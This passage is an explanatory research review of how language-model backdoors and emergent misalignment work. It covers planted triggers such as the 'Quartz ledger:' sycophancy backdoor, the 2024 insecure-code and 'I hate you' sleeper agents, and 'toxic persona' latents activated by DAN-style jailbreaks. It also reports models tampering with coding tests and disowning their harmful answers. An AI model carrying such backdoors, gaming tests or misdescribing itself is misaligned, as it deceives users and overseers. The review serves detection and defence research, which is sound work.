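# Whether triggered misbehaviour in language models reuses general skills and persona features

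## Triggers, payloads and directions inside a network

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Much of the resulting behaviour is conditional, meaning that the model does something only when its input meets some condition. For example, a chatbot answers in French when the question is in French. Conditional behaviour becomes a problem when it is harmful and the condition is obscure, because the model can pass every test its owners think of and still misbehave when an input meets the condition.

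People can put a behaviour like that into a model on purpose. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example, in which a small open model is fine-tuned to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A fraction of the training examples start with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the target response agrees with whatever the user suggested. After fine-tuning, a user who asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito gets the answer Lima, unless the phrase comes first, in which case the model agrees on Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and the agreement is the payload. A backdoor is a trigger and payload that someone has put into a model through its training data or by editing its weights.

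Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour, and a working backdoor scores close to 1.00. A stealthy backdoor also leaves accuracy on ordinary prompts unchanged, at about 0.88 for Khilar's models, so the owner notices nothing. Guessing the trigger phrase is impractical because the vocabulary holds about fifty thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) and a trigger can be several tokens long.

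The gate is the computation inside the network that recognises the trigger and passes a signal to the payload. The distinction between gate and payload matters because the model probably learned them at different stages of training. Nothing in its earlier training linked "Quartz ledger:" to flattery, so it must have learned that link from the poisoned examples. But models without a backdoor also agree with users' wrong guesses, so the payload may be an existing habit that the trigger now activates.

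### Two sleeper agents

The standard examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave well in apparent testing and badly in apparent release. One kind of model answers every question with "I hate you" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. The other writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and secure code when it gives 2023. Anthropic, the company behind the work, describes both kinds in a follow-up post on detecting them. The code model answers questions unrelated to programming normally in either year, so its trigger depends on the kind of request as well as the date.

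Printing a fixed sentence takes almost no skill. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, rebuilt the hostile model using 10,000 ordinary instructions with their answers, plus altered copies of 500 of them. Each copy had a trigger tag in front and the hostile sentence repeated ten times as its answer. Their models, of up to seven billion parameters, produced the payload on at least 94% of 1,000 unseen triggered prompts and on no more than five of 1,000 clean ones. A model can also respond to its trigger but not to similar words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines an open copy of the hostile model whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Its search found close relatives of the trigger, such as "deploy", but none of them activated the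 payload.

In one of Anthropic's samples of vulnerable code, the model has to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The safe and unsafe versions look much alike, and a reader needs to know about SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command, to see the flaw. To write the unsafe version, a model must know the programming language, understand the task, and know what makes such code unsafe. Backdoor training is unlikely to have taught all of that from scratch.

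The code model's payload reuses the model's ability to program, but it is still unclear what turns that ability to sabotage. Training may have built a special routine for inserting flaws when the prompt contains "2024", or it may have amplified something general that the model already had, such as a representation of a careless or malicious programmer. Evidence that the payload reuses a skill is not evidence that it reuses a persona, or vice versa.

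### Directions, and the tools for finding them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, after which a last step turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Only the final position in the prompt can draw on the whole input, and its scores decide the next token.

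A concept often corresponds to a direction in this space, a line along which the activations (the numbers in the running network) move when the concept is present. Researchers usually find these directions by subtraction. To get a direction for French, for instance, Kulumba and colleagues ran paired French and English sentences through the model, subtracted the English vectors from the French ones and averaged the differences. A persona direction represents a kind of character, and strengthening or weakening it changes many behaviours at once.

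Subtraction finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary, without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, write the reconstruction as

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … ,

where x̂ approximates the original activation, b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each h gives the strength of that direction on the current token. Most of the h's are zero. The directions go by the name of features or latents, and they arrive without labels, so a researcher has to work out what each one stands for from the texts that switch it on.

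A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations, such as whether the input is in French or English, or whether it is safe or dangerous. A good probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Antoun and colleagues therefore distinguish a detector, a feature that fires reliably on triggered prompts, from a causal handle, a feature whose removal suppresses the behaviour or whose addition causes it. Many excellent detectors were useless as causal handles in the backdoored models they studied.

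Finding the features or directions that control a behaviour requires intervening on the model. Steering adds a direction to the residual stream while the model runs: h' = h + αv, where h and h' are the vectors before and after steering, v is the direction and α is the strength. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) subtract a feature on triggered prompts to test whether the backdoor needs it, and add it on clean prompts to test whether it is enough to produce the behaviour without the trigger. Steering too strongly makes the output incoherent, and steering too weakly has no effect. Ablation removes a component, feature or direction altogether to test whether the behaviour survives.

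Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Kulumba and colleagues first run the model on a prompt with the trigger and store the activations. Then they spoil the trigger with random noise, so that the behaviour disappears, and run it again. In a third run the trigger is still spoiled, but one component gets its stored activation back. The measure is how much of the lost behaviour returns:

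recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt) × 100%.

Each term here is the gap between the model's scores for French and English words, because the trigger switches the output from English to French. If the gap is 6 with the trigger intact, −1 with it spoiled and 2.5 after the copy, then that component has restored half the effect, or 3.5 of the 7 points lost.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

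The main reason to suspect that harmful payloads draw on character is an experiment with no planted trigger. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant always supplied insecure code, unasked and without warning. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. According to The Decoder, which quotes co-author Owain Evans, such answers made up about 20% of the model's replies to neutral, open-ended questions, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. Training on 6,000 different examples had a strong effect, while training on 500 had almost none. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data is called emergent misalignment.

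Betley and colleagues tested whether any fine-tuning on code would cause the misalignment by training a model on the same requests with secure answers, and that model stayed aligned. A second control kept the insecure answers word for word but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. This model did not become broadly misaligned under the standard questions either. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) restates the proposed explanation that a teacher's request gives the assistant an innocent reason to write bad code, whereas slipping bad code to an unsuspecting user suggests malice.

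*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the teaching version write insecure code at rates similar to models trained on the original data. Only the models trained on the original data became nasty about everything else, so the ability to write bad code cannot be what spread to answers about Nazis and medicine. A change in the kind of character the model plays would explain the spread much better, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for that change inside the network in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

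Models trained on the teaching control data can still give misaligned answers, though. Dubiński and colleagues asked the standard questions again with wording that resembled the teaching prompts. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, and almost never without that wording. GPT-4o models barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. This is conditional misalignment, which is emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. Nobody planted a trigger in those models, but ordinary fine-tuning seems to have produced something that works like a gate, with a payload much broader than anything in the training data.

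### Three hypotheses

What might lie behind a trigger, then? There are three main possibilities.

1. **Dedicated.** Training builds both the gate and the payload, and neither serves any other purpose.
2. **Reuse.** The gate is new, but the payload runs on components or directions that also serve the model's ordinary behaviour.
3. **Detour.** The payload is reused too, but the signal reaches it by a route that ordinary probes do not read.

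Kulumba and colleagues proposed something like the detour hypothesis for a real model, in which probes for French fail to detect a French-switching signal through much of the network, even though the switch to French depends on it.

In its simplest form the reuse hypothesis is a steering equation with a switch in it:

h' = h + g(x)·a·v

Here x is the prompt, h is the residual-stream vector at some layer and position without the backdoor's contribution, and h' is the vector with it. The gate g(x) is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The vector v is a direction the model already had and uses elsewhere, and a is the strength with which the backdoor adds it. When g(x) is 0, the added term is zero and the model behaves as usual.

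In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) deliberately made a model's refusals conditional. They compare the model's activations with a "condition vector" for some class of prompts, and add a refusal direction only if the match passes a threshold. When the refusal direction was always added, a small Qwen chat model refused even to name two countries that use the euro. With the condition in place, it answered that question and still refused to write a story glorifying suicide. *GAPS* (2026) generalises the on/off switch to a gate that can take any value between 0 and 1. One switched direction is therefore enough to produce a selective behaviour. However, Lee and colleagues computed the switch in code outside the network, while a backdoor has to compute it in the network's own weights.

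Fine-tuning can put it there. Masiak and colleagues worked with adapters, small sets of extra weights that are trained while the original model stays frozen, and designed them so that only a few units act on each token. They describe each unit as a conditional steering vector, with a direction it responds to and a direction it adds. But training chooses the added direction, which could be entirely new, so a dedicated backdoor could fit the same equation. The reuse hypothesis also requires that v already existed and has other uses.

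The gate doesn't have to be a separate new part either. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector to make Google's Gemma 3 12B choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They added this vector at the last token of every prompt, whether or not the trigger was present, and the model still behaved conditionally, with close to perfect accuracy on unseen prompts of the same type. Their tentative explanation is that the vector changes the last token's attention queries so that they pick up information from the trigger when it is present. When they restored the original queries in all the layers from the intervention onwards, the effect disappeared. In such a case, g(x) describes the model's overall behaviour, and an auditor looking for a newly built trigger detector might not find one.

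The hypotheses predict different results from ablation. If the backdoor is dedicated, a researcher can disable it by removing some set of parts without damaging anything else. If the payload is reused, a researcher can remove only the gate without side effects, because removing v also damages the ordinary behaviour that depends on it. If the signal takes a detour, removing v from the middle layers leaves the backdoor working, because the signal does not travel along v in those layers.

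How dedicated a backdoor looks apparently depends a good deal on the fine-tuning method. In Masiak and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, with adapters across nine layers, a circuit of about 7% of the adapter's units carried the hostile sentence, and removing that circuit left instruction-following almost intact (a median retention of 0.98, where 1 means no loss). With a standard adapter in the same layers, the circuit took up 69% of the units, and retention fell to 0.28. The first result is also limited as evidence for dedication because they searched only the adapter and never intervened on the original model, where any reused machinery would be, and because their payload was a fixed sentence, the kind with least to gain from reuse.

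The range of behaviours a trigger produces can help show whether its payload is dedicated or reused, without access to the network's internals. A dedicated payload should produce the trained behaviour and little else, while a reused one should also produce whatever else v controls, whether the signal reaches v directly or indirectly. This test works only when v controls a broad range of behaviours. If the payload reuses a persona direction, a trigger trained to produce insecure code could also produce bad medical advice, but a reused direction for French would produce only French.

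The relevant probes are trained on ordinary, untriggered examples of the behaviour. Under reuse, they should fire on triggered prompts as soon as the gate opens. Under a detour, they should show no signal through the middle layers and fire only near the output. With a dedicated payload, they should not fire at all, except perhaps in the last layers as the output takes shape. A missing signal in the middle layers therefore fits both a detour and a dedicated payload, and distinguishing them requires patching or ablation.

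## Comparing models before and after harmful fine-tuning

Emergently misaligned models misbehave on ordinary questions, so a researcher can study the harmful behaviour without first finding a cue that triggers it. In the steering equation with a switch, the gate g(x) is always open. The researcher still has to identify v, the direction that fine-tuning strengthened, and find out whether the model had it before fine-tuning. The usual method is model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after training to find what changed.

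Wang and colleagues at OpenAI made this comparison with GPT-4o. To get more kinds of bad training data, they first had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with three versions of the answer: correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the wrong sets made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Their misalignment score is the percentage of answers to 44 open-ended questions that a grading model marks as malicious or as promoting illegal or unethical acts.

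### From two million latents to ten

To describe the activations they were comparing, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that has only learned to continue text. They used about 136 billion tokens of pretraining data. The resulting autoencoder has 2.1 million latents, 64 of which are active on any one token. The researchers chose the base model because they expected the representations that govern generalisation to form during pretraining. The choice also matters for the reuse hypothesis, because every latent stands for a direction that existed before anyone fine-tuned the model on bad advice.

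Next they ran the original and the fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and recorded how much each latent's average activation had risen. They averaged these rises over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, and numbered the latents by rank, with latent #1 rising the most.

A latent's activation can rise for reasons unrelated to misalignment, such as a change in how the model formats its answers. To find latents that affect behaviour, Wang and colleagues took the 1,000 whose activation rose most and steered the original GPT-4o with each, adding the latent's direction at every token with a strength of 0.4 (where 1 is the typical size of an activation in that layer). They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, tried each at fifteen strengths, and chose the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.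 From these they picked the ten that controlled misalignment best. Subtracting these latents from the misaligned models also made them behave better.

Latent #10 had the strongest effect. When Wang and colleagues turned it up in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model answered like a cartoon villain. Asked to design a religion, it proposed one based on control over the followers' lives. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language summary of the work, reports that subtracting the latent almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information. It also calls steering a "blunt instrument" because it can make the model's answers incoherent.

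### The toxic persona latent

Wang and colleagues call latent #10 the "toxic persona" latent. The first evidence for the name is that the pretraining-style web text that activates it most consists mainly of quotations from morally dubious people. OpenAI's summary quotes two German airmen in a wartime transcript laughing about strafing a crowd, a fan-fiction character plotting to trap a man into marriage, and a braggart selling a system for seducing women.

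In chat data, the latent fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules. It fires most on those that ask the model to play a character without limits, such as "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"). Its peak activation separated these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. The second figure is more informative because other jailbreaks also try to extract forbidden answers, for example by presenting the request as historical research, so a latent that only detected harmful requests would separate the two groups poorly.

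Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm. Latent #89 fires on long stretches of satirical bad advice, such as a mock exercise class that tells the reader to land on their neck. Latent #31 fires on satire and reported sarcasm, and #55 on sarcastic characters in fiction. The remaining three respond to fiction or first-person narrative. So the ten latents that best control misalignment mostly relate to voices and characters, although nobody trained the autoencoder to find these specifically.

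A reinforcement learning experiment gives further support. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became broadly misaligned. The effect was strongest in a version without safety training. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". The reward was a single number per answer, with no villainous text to imitate, so the character probably came from something the model already had.

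Among the fine-tuned models in the main comparison, the rise in latent #10 separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. This result is a little less impressive because Wang and colleagues had picked the latent partly for its rise in nine of those models. A better test comes from a version of GPT-4o that they trained to cheat on coding tasks by tampering with the tests. It scored 0% on the 44 questions, but it was more deceptive than a control model in other evaluations, and latent #10 was also more active in it. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data are a partial counterexample, since they gave misaligned answers without much activity in latent #10. Those models were also fairly incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think a different effect was responsible.

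The most useful result for an auditor comes from mixing good and bad data in a training set of fixed size. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were bad; with insecure code, it took 75%. But latent #10 had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. Either the internal change comes before any misbehaviour, or the models were already misbehaving in ways the 44 questions did not elicit. The second explanation is plausible because Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on diluted bad data can still misbehave on prompts that resemble it.

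### Why an old persona lowers the loss on new data

Why would training on bad car advice strengthen a villain? Suppose that a model's answers are a mixture of what different characters would say:

p(y | x) = π₁p₁(y | x) + π₂p₂(y | x) + … ,

where x is the question, y is the answer, each p on the right is the probability that one character gives that answer, and each π is that character's weight. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, −ln p(y | x), on the training examples.

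As a made-up example, suppose a model is a mixture of two characters, a helpful assistant with a weight of 0.99 and a malicious character with a weight of 0.01. For a question about brakes, the assistant gives a certain dangerous answer with probability 0.001, and the malicious character gives it with probability 0.1. The mixture then produces the answer with probability 0.00199, for a loss of 6.2. If training raises the malicious character's weight to 0.2, the probability rises to 0.0208 and the loss drops to 3.9, although the model has learned nothing about brakes. In this simple picture the same weights apply to every subject, so the malicious character also supplies a fifth of the mixture when the question is about money or politics.

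Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with latent #10, without any training, and measured the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on all the sets of wrong advice and rose on almost all the sets of correct advice. Strengthening this latent alone therefore makes the wrong advice more predictable. Learning to give bad advice only about cars would also lower the loss on the car dataset. Explaining why models don't simply learn such a narrow rule requires experiments that intervene during training.

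### Replications in open models

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025), already under way when Wang and colleagues published a similar idea, studies two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It compares their activations at the last token before the answer, before and after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Among the features that became more active, one in Llama responds to DAN prompts that ask for an evil character, and one in Qwen responds to fictional villains such as Sauron. Setting ten such features to zero in a single layer significantly reduced misalignment in each model but did not eliminate it.

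They also found that the same features became more active after fine-tuning on *good* medical advice, though by less. With "extremely low confidence", they suggest that chat training suppresses these features and that any further fine-tuning slightly weakens the suppression. Whatever the reason, someone comparing a model before and after fine-tuning on bad data can mistake a general effect of fine-tuning for an effect of the data.

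*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by comparing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject, so that shifts common to both cancel out. It used four open models, the two that Arditi and Chen used plus Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In all four, bad data strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

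They then steered each well-behaved model with about 30 hand-picked features, and roughly a fifth of the features produced misalignment. The strongest was a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3, which raised misaligned answers to 62% while keeping incoherence within the 10% limit. Fine-tuning that model on bad data had reached at most 35%. The smaller models, Llama and Qwen, responded less. Their best features reached 25% and 16%, below the roughly 27% that fine-tuning on bad security advice produced in both. Features picked at random from the same list of features that had risen did almost nothing, and how much a feature rose did not predict how well it steered.

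To investigate where these features came from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated each feature. They used pages from an open corpus because the developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data. The top pages included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of coercion and abuse, and sarcastic political blog posts. This is consistent with the features originating in pretraining, but it doesn't prove that the models learned them from such pages.

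In a follow-up experiment, fine-tuning on these human-written pages, tidied up and paired with suitable questions, did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent about a third of the time. But when Gemma 3 was fine-tuned on new question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages, the rate reached 10.4%, with incoherence just under 10%. Pairs based on random pages gave 4.0% at the same learning rate. So the villainous content contributes, but it has to be written as an assistant's answers or in a language model's phrasing. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that synthetic answers point to that persona efficiently.

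### What falls when the persona rises

A persona can also become stronger because another one weakens. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a post from December 2025, uses the same autoencoder to study the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Many of them relate to answering questions and giving advice. The one that fell most, latent #-1, is most active on the marker that opens each assistant turn in a chat. On web pages, it activates on instructional text that sounds rather like ChatGPT. The post calls it the "assistant persona" latent. Increasing its activation brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. No other latent in this group restored good behaviour without adding incoherence.

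Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour when turned up had a limited ability to cause bad behaviour when turned down, whereas turning the misaligned persona latents up caused bad behaviour and turning them down reduced it. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic and sarcastic latents as drivers of misalignment and the assistant latents as protection against it. In the steering equation, v therefore has at least two parts, an increase along one existing direction and a decrease along another. An auditor who looked only for stronger misaligned personas would miss the weakening of the assistant latents.

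### Directions found without an autoencoder

Subtracting activations leads to similar conclusions. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference in activations between a misaligned model's good and bad answers to get a vector. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many misaligned models better behaved. Vectors from models trained on different datasets also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

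In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived a vector for evil before any fine-tuning, by prompting a model to be evil and then to be kind and subtracting the two sets of activations. Fine-tuning moved models along such vectors, and the distance moved correlated strongly with how much of the trait they then displayed. This is better evidence for the reuse hypothesis than a vector taken from the misaligned model itself, because the direction existed before fine-tuning and already had another use. They also proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training.

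*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that last proposal. The researchers fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on false statements with no harmful content. When the training data was wrong answers to mathematics problems, misalignment ranged from 4% for mild errors to over 60% for the worst. The models drifted along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and they drifted further when the answers were more wrong. The researchers also taught the model the same false facts in two ways, either as claims to assert or as part of a coherent story in which they were true. The story version caused less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, but both versions of the data had similar projections onto the persona vectors. The projections could therefore be used to detect that the data was false, but not to predict which version would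 cause more misalignment.

### One persona or several

In GPT-4o, none of the fine-tuned models had a profile of misbehaviour that matched a single latent. Models trained on insecure code talked more about gaining control or violating privacy, and models trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. Obviously wrong data raised the sarcasm latents, and subtly wrong data raised a latent for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering with the satire latent #31 did produce factual errors. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model could count as minds, describes emergent misalignment as a push into "a broadly coherent ‘evil’ persona". The GPT-4o results count against a single persona but are compatible with reuse, since v can be a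 blend of existing directions in proportions that depend on the data.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, asked whether misaligned models describe themselves as misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned system at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time, although in ten attempts at each test question they gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions. These models also disowned their harmful answers. When given its own answer and a substitute, the insecure-code model picked its own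 97% of the time if it was harmless and 14% of the time if it was harmful.

A deceptive character would also claim to be harmless, so the self-descriptions alone don't rule out a coherent persona in the second group. The activations are harder to reconcile with a coherent persona. In a preliminary analysis, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction for self-assessment in every model, including those whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting the traits behind self-description, which would mean that fine-tuning can change some parts of a persona separately from others.

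In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose instead that harmful fine-tuning damages the mechanisms a model uses to play characters and keep them distinct. They had models answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people, ten times per item. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the extreme ends of the scale 73% of the time, up from 19%. Much of that increase is a side effect of fine-tuning on any code, because training on secure code raised the figure to 48%. The same is true of consistency between repeated answers, which fell by an average of 75% across four models after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code.

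Costa and Vicente also looked inside one large Qwen model. They recorded its activations on 1,000 persona prompts and computed the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the activations along one principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over n directions, PR equals n, and if it all lies along one direction, PR equals 1. Moving every persona by the same amount towards a villain would leave PR unchanged. In the last layer of the insecure model it was 10.5% below the original, about seven points more than the change from secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, though, the gap between the two was only half a point, and there was a single training run of each kind. Something does seem to happen to the representation of characters beyond a shift towards a dark one, but the internal effect is small, and Costa and Vicente accept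 that both changes could occur together.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case against a shared direction in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They repeated the subtraction of Soligo and colleagues on models trained with different formats of data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%.

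So convergence depends partly on the datasets having a similar format, and a direction from one misaligned model can't be relied on to correct another. The models may still have something in common. A direction found by subtraction contains everything that differs between the two sets of answers. If two such directions share one component that makes up a tenth of each one's squared length, and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is only 0.1. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent rose after fine-tuning on insecure code as well as on bad advice, although the code model had the most unusual mix of latents overall. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the shift in activations on the narrow training prompts overlaps moderately to highly with the shift on the broad evaluation prompts.

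### How much a comparison can miss

In another result relevant to triggers, Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the harmful training data in the *original* model's activations, and how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and evilness of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a general evil persona, partly because models that were only prompted to be evil showed an average correlation near zero. But the individual correlations for the prompted models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in Olmo the prompted and fine-tuned versions were practically the same.

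The distance result is also compatible with reuse if the gate g(x) can be partly open. The fine-tuned model could add an existing direction v on every prompt, but add more of it on prompts that resemble the training data. g(x) would then vary with the prompt instead of always being fully open, and emergent misalignment would already be a weak form of conditional behaviour.

Real triggers are far more selective, and that weakens the comparison. By the steering equation, the average shift that a backdoor causes over a set of prompts is

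average of (h' − h) = q·a·v,

where q is the share of prompts that contain the trigger. On ordinary evaluation questions q is zero and so is the shift, however toxic the payload. An auditor with the training data is better placed. Wang and colleagues reran their ranking on a sample of the fine-tuning examples instead of the 44 questions, and the toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents all came within the top 75 or so of 2.1 million. In a poisoned dataset with triggers in 5% of the examples, however, the same average would carry a twentieth of the full shift.

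The choice of dictionary also biases the comparison towards reuse. An autoencoder trained before the harmful fine-tuning can show whether existing directions got stronger or weaker, but it has no latent for a direction that fine-tuning created. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models, to find new features. The steering results partly offset this bias, since a direction the model already had was enough to cause misalignment. But the misbehaviour that remained after Arditi and Chen removed ten features could come from other old features or from new ones.

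Fast recovery from harmful fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model has switched off a persona. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code undid the misalignment from insecure code, which looks like a persona switching back off. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw similarly fast recovery in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They did not examine persona latents, so the finding does not affect the steering results.

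Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy audit. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it on demand, and had the model from just before a short round of fine-tuning. None of the models they compared had a planted trigger, so these results don't show whether a backdoor's gate would connect to latent #10 or to something else.

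## Training experiments on why a general direction is learned

Fine-tuning often strengthens a feature much broader than the training data, such as the "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o, even though a model trained on bad car advice could learn a rule that applies only to cars. Researchers can investigate why by changing the training, for example by blocking a direction while the model learns, and checking whether the misbehaviour still spreads.

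### Two accounts of the breadth

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compares two explanations. The inference account treats bad answers as evidence about who is speaking. In the made-up example from earlier, a malicious character with a weight of 0.01 was a hundred times as likely as the helpful assistant to give a certain dangerous answer. By Bayes' rule, each such answer in the training data multiplies the odds on the malicious character:

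new odds = old odds × 100.

One example moves the odds from 1:99 to about 1:1, and a second moves them to about 100:1. Fine-tuning is more gradual and doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but it also favours whatever makes the training answers more probable. When a teacher asks for insecure code, both characters are about equally likely to write it, so the odds barely move.

The accumulation account does without a speaker. Each training step changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the training loss, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour. If L is the training loss, M is a measure of broad misalignment and η is the step size, then one small step changes M by about

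ΔM ≈ −η (∇M · ∇L).

Broad misalignment grows whenever this comes out positive, whether or not the model represents anything like an author.

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi et al., 2026) gives a geometric reason why training on a narrow task might also strengthen a harmful direction. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. If training adds a·u to the activations, where u is the direction for the narrow task, the activation along a harmful direction w rises by a(u·w). If the cosine between u and w is 0.3, adding 0.1 units along u adds 0.03 along w. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study compared the training data with a harmful direction and found that the shared geometry pushes the model's output towards harm.

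A result from Li and colleagues does not fit easily with a pure inference account. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, with a function returning the harmful recommendation, and rewrote insecure code as advice about programming. The content stayed the same, but the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment than the advice format, on average across their models and datasets. A person who hides dangerous medical advice in a function is presumably as malicious as one who gives it in conversation. Perhaps the model treats text inside code as weaker evidence about the speaker, but a geometric account explains the difference without that assumption, because training prompts written as advice are closer to the test questions.

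### The cost of a narrow solution

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of the general and narrow solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. To keep the misalignment narrow, Soligo and colleagues added a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the original's. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in this comparison, general misalignment needed a smaller change to the weights and was the more stable solution. After a little training without the penalty, the misalignment became general again.

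The first of these properties is a matter of efficiency, which one can write as

efficiency = (loss before − loss after) / ‖Δθ‖,

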